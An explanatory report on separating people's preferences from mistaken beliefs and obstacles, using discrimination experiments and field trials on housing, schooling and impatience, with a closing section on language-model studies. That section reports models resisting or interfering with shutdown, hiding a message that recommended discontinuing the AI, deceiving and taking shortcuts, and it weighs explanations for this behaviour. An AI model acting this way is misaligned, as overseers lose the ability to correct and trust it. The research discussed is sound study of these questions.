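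Employers paid Indians more than Americans. The two groups scored about the same, but the employers wrongly believed that Indians would score much higher. Given that belief, they paid Indians 0.58 cents too little, so any prejudice would have been against Indians. An analyst who assumed that the employers' beliefs were accurate would instead conclude that they were prejudiced against Americans.

Men scored 3.32 points higher than women but earned only 1.05 cents more, so the usual method implies a prejudice against men worth 2.27 cents. The estimate falls to 0.84 cents when it is based on what employers believed about performance. Bohren and colleagues add that paying groups more equally than the groups' performance would justify may reflect a concern for fairness instead of hostility to the better-paid group.

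Even these smaller remainders may not reflect preferences. In all three comparisons, wages differed less than employers expected scores to differ. That would happen if employers were unsure of their estimates and based wages only partly on them, whatever they felt about the groups. Employers might also have adjusted their estimates to justify the wages they had already offered. But employers who could earn a large bonus for accuracy gave almost the same estimates as those who couldn't.

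Bohren and colleagues then told the employers each group's true average and asked them to set wages for ten more workers. The wage advantage for Indians fell by half, from 2.14 cents to 1.07. The disadvantage for women grew from 1.05 cents to 1.69, although the evidence for this change was clear only after the researchers controlled for workers' other characteristics. Employers had underestimated how much better the men in this sample had done, so correcting that belief widened the gender wage gap.

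Bohren and colleagues conclude that mistaken beliefs caused most of the original discrimination. The result for nationality supports this conclusion, but about half of the Indians' advantage remained in the simplest comparison. The employers may have had some preference for Indian workers, or they may not have fully believed the new figures. The researchers didn't ask the employers for their estimates again, so they can't tell which explanation is right from this experiment.

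Correcting beliefs may also help in a harder case, in which an employer thinks badly of a group because she dislikes its members. Bohren and colleagues expect accurate information to change the behaviour of someone who is merely mistaken but not of someone whose belief is an excuse for hostility. This test could misclassify an employer as hostile when she only distrusts the researchers.

Outside the laboratory, it is often hard to know what is accurate. Records of performance at work are less trustworthy than scores in the experiment, where everyone answered the same kind of questions and nobody's prejudice could affect the result. Bohren and colleagues cite evidence that police officers are more likely to understate a driver's speed when the driver is white than when the driver is from a minority. They also cite a baseball study in which minority pitchers expected unfair treatment from umpires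 and changed how they pitched, which made their results look worse. An analyst who used such records to check whether people's beliefs were accurate could mistake the effects of discrimination for a real difference in ability or behaviour.

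## Field trials that change information or costs

Field trials can show what people would have done if they had known more or faced fewer obstacles, which records of decisions seldom show. Researchers choose some people at random, tell them a fact or remove a cost, and compare their later choices with everyone else's. If people already knew the facts and were doing what they wanted, the change should make little difference.

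Suppose moving to a better neighbourhood would be worth v dollars to a mother, and she expects the search to cost her c in money, time and worry. She moves if v is greater than c. If c is $3,000 and she stays, an observer learns only that v is below $3,000, which could be true whether she would love to leave or hate to. If researchers cut c to $500 and she moves, v must have been between $500 and $3,000, so she wanted to leave all along.

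This reasoning can go wrong whether she moves or stays. The people offering help may also talk her into wanting the new neighbourhood, give her the impression that the authorities expect her to go, or reward her for going, so she might move even if v had been negative. If she stays, they may have removed the wrong obstacle, since help with the search makes no difference to a woman whom every landlord turns down.

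### Where families in Seattle live

American families who receive housing vouchers, which pay part of their rent, mostly live in neighbourhoods where poor children tend to stay poor as adults, though many could find similar rents in better areas nearby. Some economists who fitted models to such choices concluded that poor families strongly prefer poorer areas. Bergman, Chetty and colleagues (2024), in *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, tested this with 712 families in and around Seattle who had a child under 15 and were about to receive vouchers. They defined "high-opportunity" areas as roughly the top third locally for how well children from poor families had done as adults.

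In the first phase, with 425 families, half received the housing authority's standard briefing. The other half also got about six hours of help per family from "navigators", who explained which areas were good for children, helped with applications, approached landlords and paid some deposits and fees. Families could use their vouchers anywhere, but the extra help was only for moves to high-opportunity areas. The help raised the share of families who moved to these areas from 15.4 to 53.2 percent. About 87 percent of each group found a home, so the help changed where families lived but not whether they found a home.

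In the second phase, Bergman and colleagues gave 287 families different amounts of help:

| Help offered | Moved to a high-opportunity area |
|---|---|
| Standard briefing only | 12.5% |
| Information and money for moving costs | 21.4% |
| Information, money and limited help from a navigator | 26.3% |
| Full help | 53.3% |

If the researchers had offered only information and money, they would have found an increase of 8.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. They might have concluded that most families preferred to stay where they were. An earlier trial in Chicago offered $500 and some light counselling, and it had no effect on where families moved.

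A large response to help could also mean that most families hardly cared where they lived and needed only a small push. Bergman and colleagues reject this explanation because people who are nearly indifferent should respond to money too. The money was worth an average of $1,090 to a family that moved to a high-opportunity area, nearly a month's income, yet few families moved for it. This is good evidence that something other than preference was holding them back. But it doesn't show that they strongly wanted to leave, because even a family that doesn't care where it lives can't use money for a deposit if no landlord will rent to it.

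Families' later choices and feelings are more informative. Among families who had found a home and still had vouchers three years later, 58.6 percent of those offered help lived in high-opportunity areas, compared with 22.4 percent of the others. Some may have stayed only to avoid another search, this time without a navigator. In interviews with 130 families, 64.2 percent of those offered help were very satisfied with their new neighbourhood, compared with 45.5 percent of the rest, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.066).

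The navigators may also have changed what some families wanted. Before the trial, 119 families in the first phase did not feel good about moving to any of the high-opportunity areas the researchers named. With help, 53.4 percent of them moved to such an area, the same proportion as among the families who had liked the idea. The reluctant families may have dismissed these areas because they thought no landlord there would take them, or the navigators may have persuaded them. Bergman and colleagues favour the first explanation, since many parents told interviewers they had expected to fail. But 31 percent of the families who moved to high-opportunity areas with help said the programme had made them keener to go.

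Bergman and colleagues conclude that many low-income families have no strong preference for staying in low-opportunity areas. The evidence supports this conclusion, at least for Seattle. A federal programme is meant to test similar help in nine other cities.

The trial is weaker evidence about differences between groups. Without help, 11.2 percent of Black families and 19.6 percent of white families moved to high-opportunity areas. With help, 48.0 percent of Black families and 62.3 percent of white families did. Both groups had faced serious obstacles, but the gap between them, in percentage points, didn't shrink. Different wishes or discrimination by landlords could explain the remaining gap. So could chance, since the trial included only 204 Black and 103 white families.

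### What parents know about schools

Low-income parents in the United States seem to give less weight to academic quality when they can choose among public schools. They may care less about it, or they may not know which schools are good. A father who underestimates how much better a distant school's scores are may choose the local one, and so seem to care less about scores than he does.

In *Information, School Choice, and Academic Achievement*, Hastings and Weinstein (2007) studied what happened when lower-income families in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, received test scores directly. They used a change in 2004, when the district put a new federal education law into effect, and their own 2006 field experiment. In a companion paper on the experiment, *Preferences, Information, and Parental Choice Behavior in Public School Choice*, Hastings, Van Weelden and Weinstein describe giving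 parents a simple sheet with each school's average scores and, in some cases, the estimated odds of getting in.

The information significantly increased the share of parents who chose higher-scoring schools, so at least some parents had cared more about scores than their earlier choices suggested. Parents were also more likely to choose a higher-scoring school over the one where their child had a guaranteed place if the higher-scoring school was nearby. A mother who cared about scores but had no good school within reach might read the same sheet, change nothing, and look as though she didn't care.

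The sheet may have changed how much some parents valued test scores, as well as correcting their mistakes. A district that prints scores and leaves out a school's music lessons, discipline or friendliness may lead parents to think that scores should matter most. An analyst would count that change in values as an effect of better information. But Hastings and Weinstein also found evidence that children who attended higher-scoring schools then did better in tests, so parents who already wanted good results had reason to use the information.

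### Why able students don't apply to a top university

High-achieving American students from low-income families often don't apply to selective universities, even when these would cost them less. For a Michigan family earning under $30,000, a year at the University of Michigan cost $3,249 after grants, compared with $12,316 at the much less selective Eastern Michigan University. A student who applies only to Eastern Michigan may prefer it, or may not know what each university would cost her after grants.

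Telling students the facts has usually changed little, but there is an exception from the Dominican Republic, where only 30 percent of young people finished high school. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2021), students there thought each extra year of schooling would raise their wages by about 2 percent, while the measured figure was about 10 percent. In a 2010 study, Robert Jensen told students at randomly chosen schools the higher figure, and they raised their estimates. Over the four years of high school, the lower figure implies a wage increase of about 9 percent and the higher one about 40 percent. A patient student could reasonably drop out if she expected 9 percent and stay if she expected 40, so leaving school early needn't mean that she cared little about her future.

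*Closing the Gap* (Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues, 2021) tested a different approach with 3,910 low-income students whose grades and test scores made them plausible candidates for the University of Michigan. The researchers randomized by high school so that classmates would get the same treatment. Students at half the schools received a brightly colored packet from the university promising four years of free tuition if they were admitted, with no financial aid forms to fill in.

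The share who applied rose from 26 to 68 percent, and the share who enrolled from 12 to 27 percent. Yet the university gave up almost no tuition revenue, because about 90 percent of its low-income students already got at least free tuition. In both groups, students who enrolled received roughly $24,000 in grants in their first year. Each packet cost about $10. About a quarter of the extra students who enrolled would otherwise not have gone to any college, and the rest would have gone to less selective ones.

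The price hardly changed, so the students who responded can't have stayed away because they thought Michigan wasn't worth its true price. But Dynarski and colleagues changed several other things at once. The promise made the price certain. A letter from the university's president praised the student's achievements, which may have raised her estimate of her chances or made her feel wanted. The researchers also wrote to parents and school principals, who may have encouraged her. They didn't test these parts separately because they had expected much smaller effects.

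A later experiment, *The Power of Certainty* (Burland, Dynarski and colleagues, 2023), compared an unconditional offer of free tuition with one that required proof of need. The conditional offer had a much smaller effect. Either doubt about qualifying or the work of proving need therefore puts many students off, even when a large university promises the money.

The original trial also shows how an obstacle can create an apparent difference between groups. Without the packet, 46 percent of students at city schools applied, compared with 16 percent of those in towns and rural areas. An observer could easily have concluded that rural students didn't want to go to a top university or leave home. With the packet, about 76 percent of city students and 64 percent of town and rural students applied, so the gap shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12. The gap in enrolment fell from 14 points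 to less than 8, but there is only weak evidence that the offer's effect on enrolment differed by place.

Dynarski and colleagues estimate that 30 percent of the students would have applied anyway, 38 percent applied only because of the offer, and 32 percent would not apply even with it. Those who still didn't apply may have wanted a different kind of college or a life closer to home, and some may never have opened the packet. About 40 percent of the students who were sent a packet visited the website it advertised, so at least that many read the packet, but nobody knows how many others did.

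### Impatience and the days before payday

Poor people often choose a smaller sum now over a larger one later, which can look as if they value the future less. In experiments, broken promises made children less willing to wait for a marshmallow. A shortage of cash can similarly make adults less willing to wait for money.

Suppose two sisters both have a weekly discount factor γ of 0.99, which makes them very patient. One has $100 to spend this week and $100 next week. The other has had to pay for medicine, so she has $50 this week and $100 next week, and nobody will lend to her. An extra dollar is worth more to someone who has less to spend. If its value is u′, a researcher who asks a sister to give up a dollar this week must offer her at least

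u′(this week) / (γ × u′(next week))

next week. Let the value of an extra dollar be 1 divided by the amount she has to spend. The first sister will then accept $1.01, but the second will want $2.02. An analyst who ignores the medicine will conclude that the second sister's γ is about 0.5.

Access to credit would also change her answer. If she could borrow at 5 percent a week, she would accept any offer above $1.05, because she could borrow a dollar this week and repay the loan from the researcher's payment. Her answer would then mostly reflect the interest rate she faces rather than her patience. Dean and Sautmann worked out the general argument for people who have limited access to credit and suffer financial shocks.

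In a time-preference experiment in Mali, Dean and Sautmann (2021) found that people's answers varied with their savings and with financial shocks (*Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*). They conclude that such experiments may fail to measure preferences but can help identify who is short of credit.

People with more savings might also be more patient, which could be why they saved. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) avoided this problem in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* by randomly assigning low-income Americans to take an online survey before or after payday. On average, the two groups should have had the same tastes, but those surveyed before payday had less cash. They acted as if they were more *present-biased* about money (giving extra weight to getting it immediately).

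They showed no such difference when choosing when to do tedious tasks. We should expect this if they were short of cash, because postponing a task doesn't provide any. If they had become more impatient in general, they should have put off more of the work too. Carvalho and colleagues also found no difference in risk-taking, the quality of people's decisions or their performance on cognitive tests, so lower skill is an unlikely explanation, which leaves the shortage of cash as the only remaining cause of those they measured. But the study compared similar people a few days apart, so it doesn't show that rich and poor people are equally patient.

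Economists disagree about how much such constraints distort the usual experiments. In *How soon is now?*, Balakrishnan and colleagues describe one side as arguing that people's answers mostly reflect their access to cash and the interest rates they face outside the laboratory. The other side replies that there is little evidence that people connect moderate payments in an experiment with the rest of their finances. If the second sister thought about the researcher's offer on its own, her medicine bill wouldn't affect her answer. The results from Mali suggest that at least some people do make the connection.

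Some evidence also suggests that losing money can make people act more impatiently even when they don't need cash. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* reports a laboratory study in which all the payments were earnings during the experiment, so nobody had to choose the earlier sum to buy food. The study varied both how much people started with and whether their income then changed, to separate the effect of being poor from the effect of becoming poorer. If a fall in income makes people discount the future more, then part of the gap between people in hard times and those in good times is a real difference in patience, though it may last only as long as the hard times do.

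*Present-Biased Preferences and Credit Card Borrowing* (2010) compared people's choices between sooner and later payments of real money with their credit reports and tax returns. Present-biased people were more likely to have credit card debt and owed significantly more, even after the analysis controlled for income and credit constraints. Those constraints could still explain part of the link if they were measured imperfectly, and large debts may make people want cash sooner. Even if present bias does increase borrowing, that isn't clearly a difference in values, because present bias leads people to abandon their own plans, which this report counts as a lack of skill.

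### When better information changes little

A school's *value added* is how much it improves its students' results beyond what their earlier results would predict. Ainsworth, Dehejia and colleagues (2023) found that Romanian families could have chosen schools with value added one standard deviation higher. They asked how much of this gap was due to ignorance and how much to a preference for other features of a school.

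Many households were poorly informed. Dehejia reports that their beliefs about the schools in their town explained less than a fifth of the variation in measured value added. Randomly selected households that were told the figures chose schools with up to 0.2 standard deviations more value added. Dehejia, Ainsworth and colleagues report that the effect was stronger for low-achieving students and for those who hadn't got into their top two choices.

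A trial like this can't show what would happen if every family knew the truth, since some may forget or distrust what a researcher tells them. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore used families' choices to estimate how much families cared about each feature of a school as they perceived it. Families cared about value added, but they also cared strongly about the quality of the other students and the curriculum. The model implies that fully correcting families' beliefs would remove at most a quarter of the value added they leave unused.

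Correcting a parent's mistaken belief about schools does not always change her choice. Suppose a mother cares equally about value added and the quality of her daughter's classmates, both measured in standard deviations. School A's value added is one standard deviation higher than school B's, but she thinks their value added is equal. If B's classmates are better by half a standard deviation, she picks B but would switch to A if she knew the truth. If they are better by one and a half standard deviations, she picks B even if she knows the truth.

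This is the strongest evidence from these trials that preferences can matter more than information. The researchers measured beliefs, changed them at random and still found that most of the behaviour would stay the same. Not every choice of a less effective school is an error that a leaflet could correct.

Some of the estimated preferences may still reflect beliefs that the researchers didn't correct. A father may want his son to have able classmates because the boy enjoys their company, or because the father thinks their families will help his son find a job. If he is wrong about the jobs, information about value added won't change his mind, but information about jobs might. An obstacle that the model leaves out, such as a difficult bus journey, could also look like a dislike of the school. The study explains why families in general don't choose the most effective schools, not whether rich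 and poor families want different things.

### Comparing the trials

The table shows how far each change moved people towards what an outsider might have thought best for them. For Seattle and Michigan, it gives the share of people who would otherwise have done something else but changed their choice because of the offer. The Romanian figure comes from the model of perfectly informed families.

| Study | Change | Gap | Share closed |
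|---|---|---|---|
| Bergman and colleagues | Information and money | Families not moving to a high-opportunity area | 10% |
| Bergman and colleagues | Full help | Families not moving to a high-opportunity area | 47% |
| Dynarski and colleagues | Promise of free tuition | Students not applying to Michigan | 57% |
| Dynarski and colleagues | Promise of free tuition | Students not enrolling at Michigan | 17% |
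| Ainsworth and colleagues | Fully correct beliefs | Value added left unused | At most 25% |

An average of these figures would mean very little because each depends on a chosen target. The Seattle figures would reach 100 percent only if every family moved to a high-opportunity area, but some families have good reasons to live near relatives or jobs. The two Michigan figures come from the same packets and students, and differ because the university rejected many of the new applicants. Neither measures what share of the original behaviour was due to values.

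As a measure of obstacles, the share for Seattle is too high if navigators talked some families into moving, and the share for Michigan is too low if some students threw their packets away unopened. The families in the trials had also waited about a year and a half for a voucher, and the students were already near the top of their class. The same help might do much less for families who had never applied for a voucher, or much more in a city where landlords are easier to persuade.

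Even within one trial, the effects of removing different obstacles may not add up. In Seattle, information and money raised the rate of moves by about 9 percentage points, and the full programme, which included personal help from navigators, raised it by about 41. Bergman and colleagues point out that the navigators' help might not have been enough without the information and money, so the extra 32 points may not be due to that help alone. If a family needs both a deposit and a willing landlord to move, supplying only one has no effect, and the effect of supplying both can't be divided between them.

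## Language models: different goals or failure to act on them

Researchers who study language models can put one model in the same situation thousands of times, change a single sentence, and compare what it does. Bergman and colleagues could not make such a direct comparison, because they could not give the same Seattle family both the standard briefing and the full help. With some models, researchers can also read the numbers that the model computes on its way to an answer. They use these methods to investigate whether a model that acts badly has the wrong goal, misreads its situation, or fails to act on what it has worked out. "Goal" and "belief" here mean whatever best explains and predicts the model's behaviour, whether or not it has an inner life.

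### What remained of models' survey answers

Many researchers have given language models opinion surveys written for people and checked which human groups' answers the models' answers most resemble. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested this method on 43 models with 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter.

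All the models favoured particular answer letters, and small models often picked A whatever it stood for. Suppose a model always picks A. It will seem to represent a population of men if A stands for "male", and a population of women if someone swaps the answers. Two models can then appear to hold different opinions because one is more biased towards A.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for this by asking each question with the answers in many different orders and averaging the results. For *base models*, which are trained only to predict text, every answer to every question then came out about equally likely, and the differences between models nearly disappeared. Models with further training to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but they didn't generally come closer to the census. Even GPT-4, which came closest, was nearer to the census than to an even split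 on only 6 of the 25 questions.

The correction also offers a simpler explanation for the earlier finding by Santurkar and colleagues that base models' opinions were closest to those of moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with lower incomes. In the survey they used, these groups' answers were closest to an even split, so a model that guessed would resemble them most without sharing their opinions, much as someone who guesses on a list of gambles can appear cautious.

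Averaging over answer orders can make a model that always picks the same label look as if it finds both options equally good, as Won, Jang and Kim (2026) show in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*. They gave nine newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 18 dilemmas with two defensible options each. They asked each question 40 times and swapped the labels half the time. On one dilemma, Opus answered B all 40 times. Because B stood for each option half the time, Opus's average was an even split between them.

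Opus stuck to one letter in this way on 11 of the 18 dilemmas and DeepSeek V4 Flash on all 18, whereas a model that chose at random would appear to do so on about six. When Won and colleagues let the models reason before answering, both figures fell to four, and both models took clearer sides. An even split after correction is therefore weak evidence that a model has no leaning. Won and colleagues don't treat the answers after reasoning as the models' true values either. But some disagreements remained after their checks. Opposite choices accounted for 73 to 88 percent of the measured distance between Grok-3 and five models made by other companies.

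The newest models can also give stable answers. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave two questionnaires to eight models from six companies, and each model gave much the same answers when asked again. All eight agreed on about half of the positions in the longer questionnaire, but only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed collectivism. On the shorter one, the models on average described the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than a sample of 5,171 adults did.

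Many of these items are about beliefs. A model that describes the world as dangerous may have the same goals as one that describes it as safe, and give more cautious advice only because its beliefs differ. The pessimism may come from developers' later training, though the evidence is from only one pair of models. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on three of the four scales, and the finished version scored well below it on all three. The answers also changed when Lopez-Sola and colleagues added a sentence telling the model that it was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes.

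### Choices that change with the task

Some researchers ask models to choose between two outcomes at a time instead of answering questionnaires. Mazeika and colleagues did this with 500 outcomes and 23 models, and argued that coherent value systems emerge as models get larger. Newer models are just as consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to some of the choices made by each of seven models, and the rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the rest. But it reports a gap between such rankings and the models' behaviour.

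Consistent choices in one setting may not carry over to another. For *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, either by asking the question directly or by making the choice part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across these settings. However, their exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate of two lives to one into about five to one, or about 0.8 to one. Rewording the question had a much smaller effect.

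A speechwriter who praises a policy for one client and attacks it for another hasn't changed her mind. Likewise, a model asked to write a Reddit post may produce what such a post would contain. The task then acts as a constraint, and the model's choice reveals little about its own values. Or the model may have no values apart from the ones it expresses in each setting. Trhlik and colleagues lean towards this second explanation and describe models' preferences as a family of stances, but their data fit both. Either way, a difference between two models that appears when they are asked a question directly may shrink or reverse when both are given a task.

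### Knowing the right move and making another

A model can also fail at a task whose goal nobody disputes. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and inspect. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. At each step it saw the whole grid and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 200 attempts, which contained 3,194 decisions.

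To estimate what the model believed, they trained *probes*, small programs that predict a fact from the model's *activations*, the numbers inside it as it processes text. The probes predicted where the model was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and these predictions together gave a probability for each of the 142 possible situations.

To estimate what the model valued, Okcu and colleagues used IRL with the Boltzmann formula. They set β to 1 and assumed that the model looks only one step ahead, so that a move is worth as much as the situation it leads to. A move's regret is how much less it is worth than the best move. Because the probes leave some doubt about the situation, the researchers averaged the regret over all the possibilities. This average splits exactly into two parts:

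regret = R + I

R, the *belief-action gap*, is how much the model loses by not making the move that is best on average given its estimated beliefs. I, the *value of perfect information*, is how much more it could gain on average if it knew its situation for certain.

Suppose the probes give a 60 percent chance that the model is on a square where going up is worth 10 and going right is worth nothing, and a 40 percent chance that it is on a square where those values are reversed. The model goes right, which is worth 4 on average. Going up would have been worth 6, so R is 2. If it knew for certain which square it was on, it could always get 10, so I is 4, and the total regret is 6.

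Okcu and colleagues measured both parts twice, once when they forced the model to move immediately and once after it had reasoned:

| Decisions | R before reasoning | R after | I before reasoning | I after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,194 | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| 2,465 in which every probe was right | 0.514 | 0.288 | 0.163 | 0.266 |
| 762 in situations new to the probes | 0.316 | 0.199 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

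After reasoning, total regret over all decisions fell from 0.681 to 0.582. The model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, although those beliefs had become vaguer. In new situations, the probes identified the model's exact square 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent after. The model may still have represented its position elsewhere, since a probe detects information only in the part of the model that researchers examine.

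More direct evidence comes from three decisions in which the model walked into a wall. When the researchers asked it separately about the same grid, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. These are only three cases, and the question may have prompted the model to work out something it hadn't considered when it moved. But false beliefs also explained few of its changes of mind. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to see which move it favoured and what it reported about the grid. Its favoured move changed 682 times, but at least one of its six reports changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those cases.

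The model's own written reasoning strongly influenced its moves. When the researchers inserted a sentence asserting that its second choice was correct, it usually switched. It did so in 62.5 percent of cases even when it had given its eventual move a probability of at least 95 percent. A neutral sentence changed the favoured move in only 9.6 percent of cases. If one sentence can change the model's choice, it may pick a bad move without any lasting preference for it.

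The weakest part of the study is its estimate of the model's values. In situations not used for fitting, the inferred values predicted 29.2 percent of moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four moves. If the inferred values are wrong, R includes the researchers' errors as well as the model's, and even a slightly wrong account of how an agent chooses can badly distort the values inferred from its choices. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so R may have fallen partly because the second set fits the model's behaviour better.

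A control experiment partly addresses this problem. When Okcu and colleagues fitted the values to the best possible moves in a four-room grid instead of the model's own moves, accuracy rose from 45.4 to 96.0 percent. So the model's activations contain enough information to tell good moves from bad ones. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses this information, and Okcu and colleagues don't claim to have identified the cause of each failure.

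Other work supports the idea that models can fail to use what they know. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this "knowing-doing gap" in noughts and crosses and simple games of chance, and narrowed it by training models with rewards on their own reasoning. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a model's skill at a larger task from its performance on small subtasks, then compares that estimate with how well the model does the whole task. Most models fell short of their estimated ability on some tasks, especially when they had to gather information. They may not have pursued the goal fully, or they may have lacked skill at combining subtasks, which the subtasks don't test.

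### Random errors and consistent ones

If a model behaves badly in a different way each time it faces the same situation, a steady wrong goal probably isn't the cause. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of models' error was random. They gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini the same exam questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became. Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller models on easy questions, but often less consistent errors on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

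This conclusion relies on consistent errors being signs of a wrong goal, but a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a science question more likely has a false belief. Similarly, a chess beginner who wants to win can make the same mistake every time because he never looks along the long diagonals. Random errors don't rule out a harmful goal either, since someone pursuing one can also blunder. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical essay, adds that the measure is only the proportion of a model's error that is random. A model that makes hardly any errors can therefore score as highly incoherent if those few are random, and the score doesn't show whether the model would pursue goals against people's interests.

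### Why some models resisted shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models interfered with a shutdown. The models were working through a series of maths problems when they received a message that their machine would shut down before they could finish. They may have valued their own survival, or they may have had two conflicting instructions and not known which took priority.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested the second explanation by changing the instructions in a similar experiment. Its researchers counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it went straight ahead with the step that would trigger the shutdown. Each version had 1,000 runs:

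| What the model knew | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown until the message came | 7% |
| It might get such a message and must allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown mattered more than any other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| The shutdown would come only after it had finished its task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each. If the models had strongly valued survival, the threat of replacement should have made at least some of them resist. Gemini's written reasoning also suggests a false belief. In a third of the first-version runs where it didn't comply, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance, although a mild preference for survival remained possible.

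*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reported that Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance to shutdown but did not end it. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) later ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 percent of trials even though their instructions explicitly forbade it. The strength, clarity and position of the instruction all affected how often models interfered. In Google DeepMind's own experiment, Palisade's wording worked less well than DeepMind's.

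The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts. Unclear priorities explain much of the resistance in these experiments, but they are a less convincing explanation for a model that almost always does what its instructions forbid.

Some readers of Google DeepMind's post proposed a third explanation. A model trying to finish a task has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it isn't confused and doesn't value survival for its own sake, because it can't finish once the machine is off. This fits the finding that the models always complied once the task was done. It is less reassuring than confusion would be, because almost any unfinished task gives a model the same reason to avoid shutdown, and a clear instruction helps only if somebody has thought to write one.

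### Changing one thing at a time

The UK AI Security Institute applied the same method on a larger scale in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed 23 models in 11 office scenarios where they could act against people's wishes, for instance by hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. Over more than 600,000 runs, the researchers randomly varied 12 features of the scenarios. Six of these features should matter to a model that pursues a goal strategically, including whether people's aims conflict with its own and whether the bad action would work. The other six included the date, irrelevant text and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour.

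The two groups of features explained the models' behaviour about equally well. A stated goal and a conflict of goals each multiplied the odds of bad behaviour by roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10 percent to about 14. In *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, UK AISI takes this as evidence that some earlier examples of bad behaviour partly reflected genuine misalignment, but adds that a conflict might instead make the bad action more noticeable to the model. The stated goals also came from the models' instructions, so a model could pursue one without having any goal of its own. The even split also depends on which 12 features the researchers chose.

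At first, Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost no bad behaviour and had to adjust their scenarios to produce some. Such adjustments can create a false result. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. The model will probably misbehave less even if the threat had no effect on its behaviour, because they tuned the rest of the scenario with the threat in place. To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted the scenarios using random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

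Detailed investigations of single cases have found other motives. *Model Incrimination*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes a method in which researchers look for possible explanations in a model's written reasoning, then test them by changing the situation. It attributes shortcuts by Kimi K2 Thinking to a real tendency to prefer less effort. The researchers found no sign that the model thought it was going against the user's wishes, but other possible influences limited their confidence in this. *Why Did My Model Do That?* traces a case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to the model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had made up and attributed to it.

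Both rely on changing the prompt or the situation, and *Why Did My Model Do That?* warns that it can be hard to know what such a change alters. For example, adding a sentence that gives shutdown priority over the maths problems makes clear which instruction comes first, but it may also lead the model to conclude that the shutdown message isn't part of the puzzle. If the model then complies, the experiment can't show whether it had been unsure of its instructions or had misread its situation.
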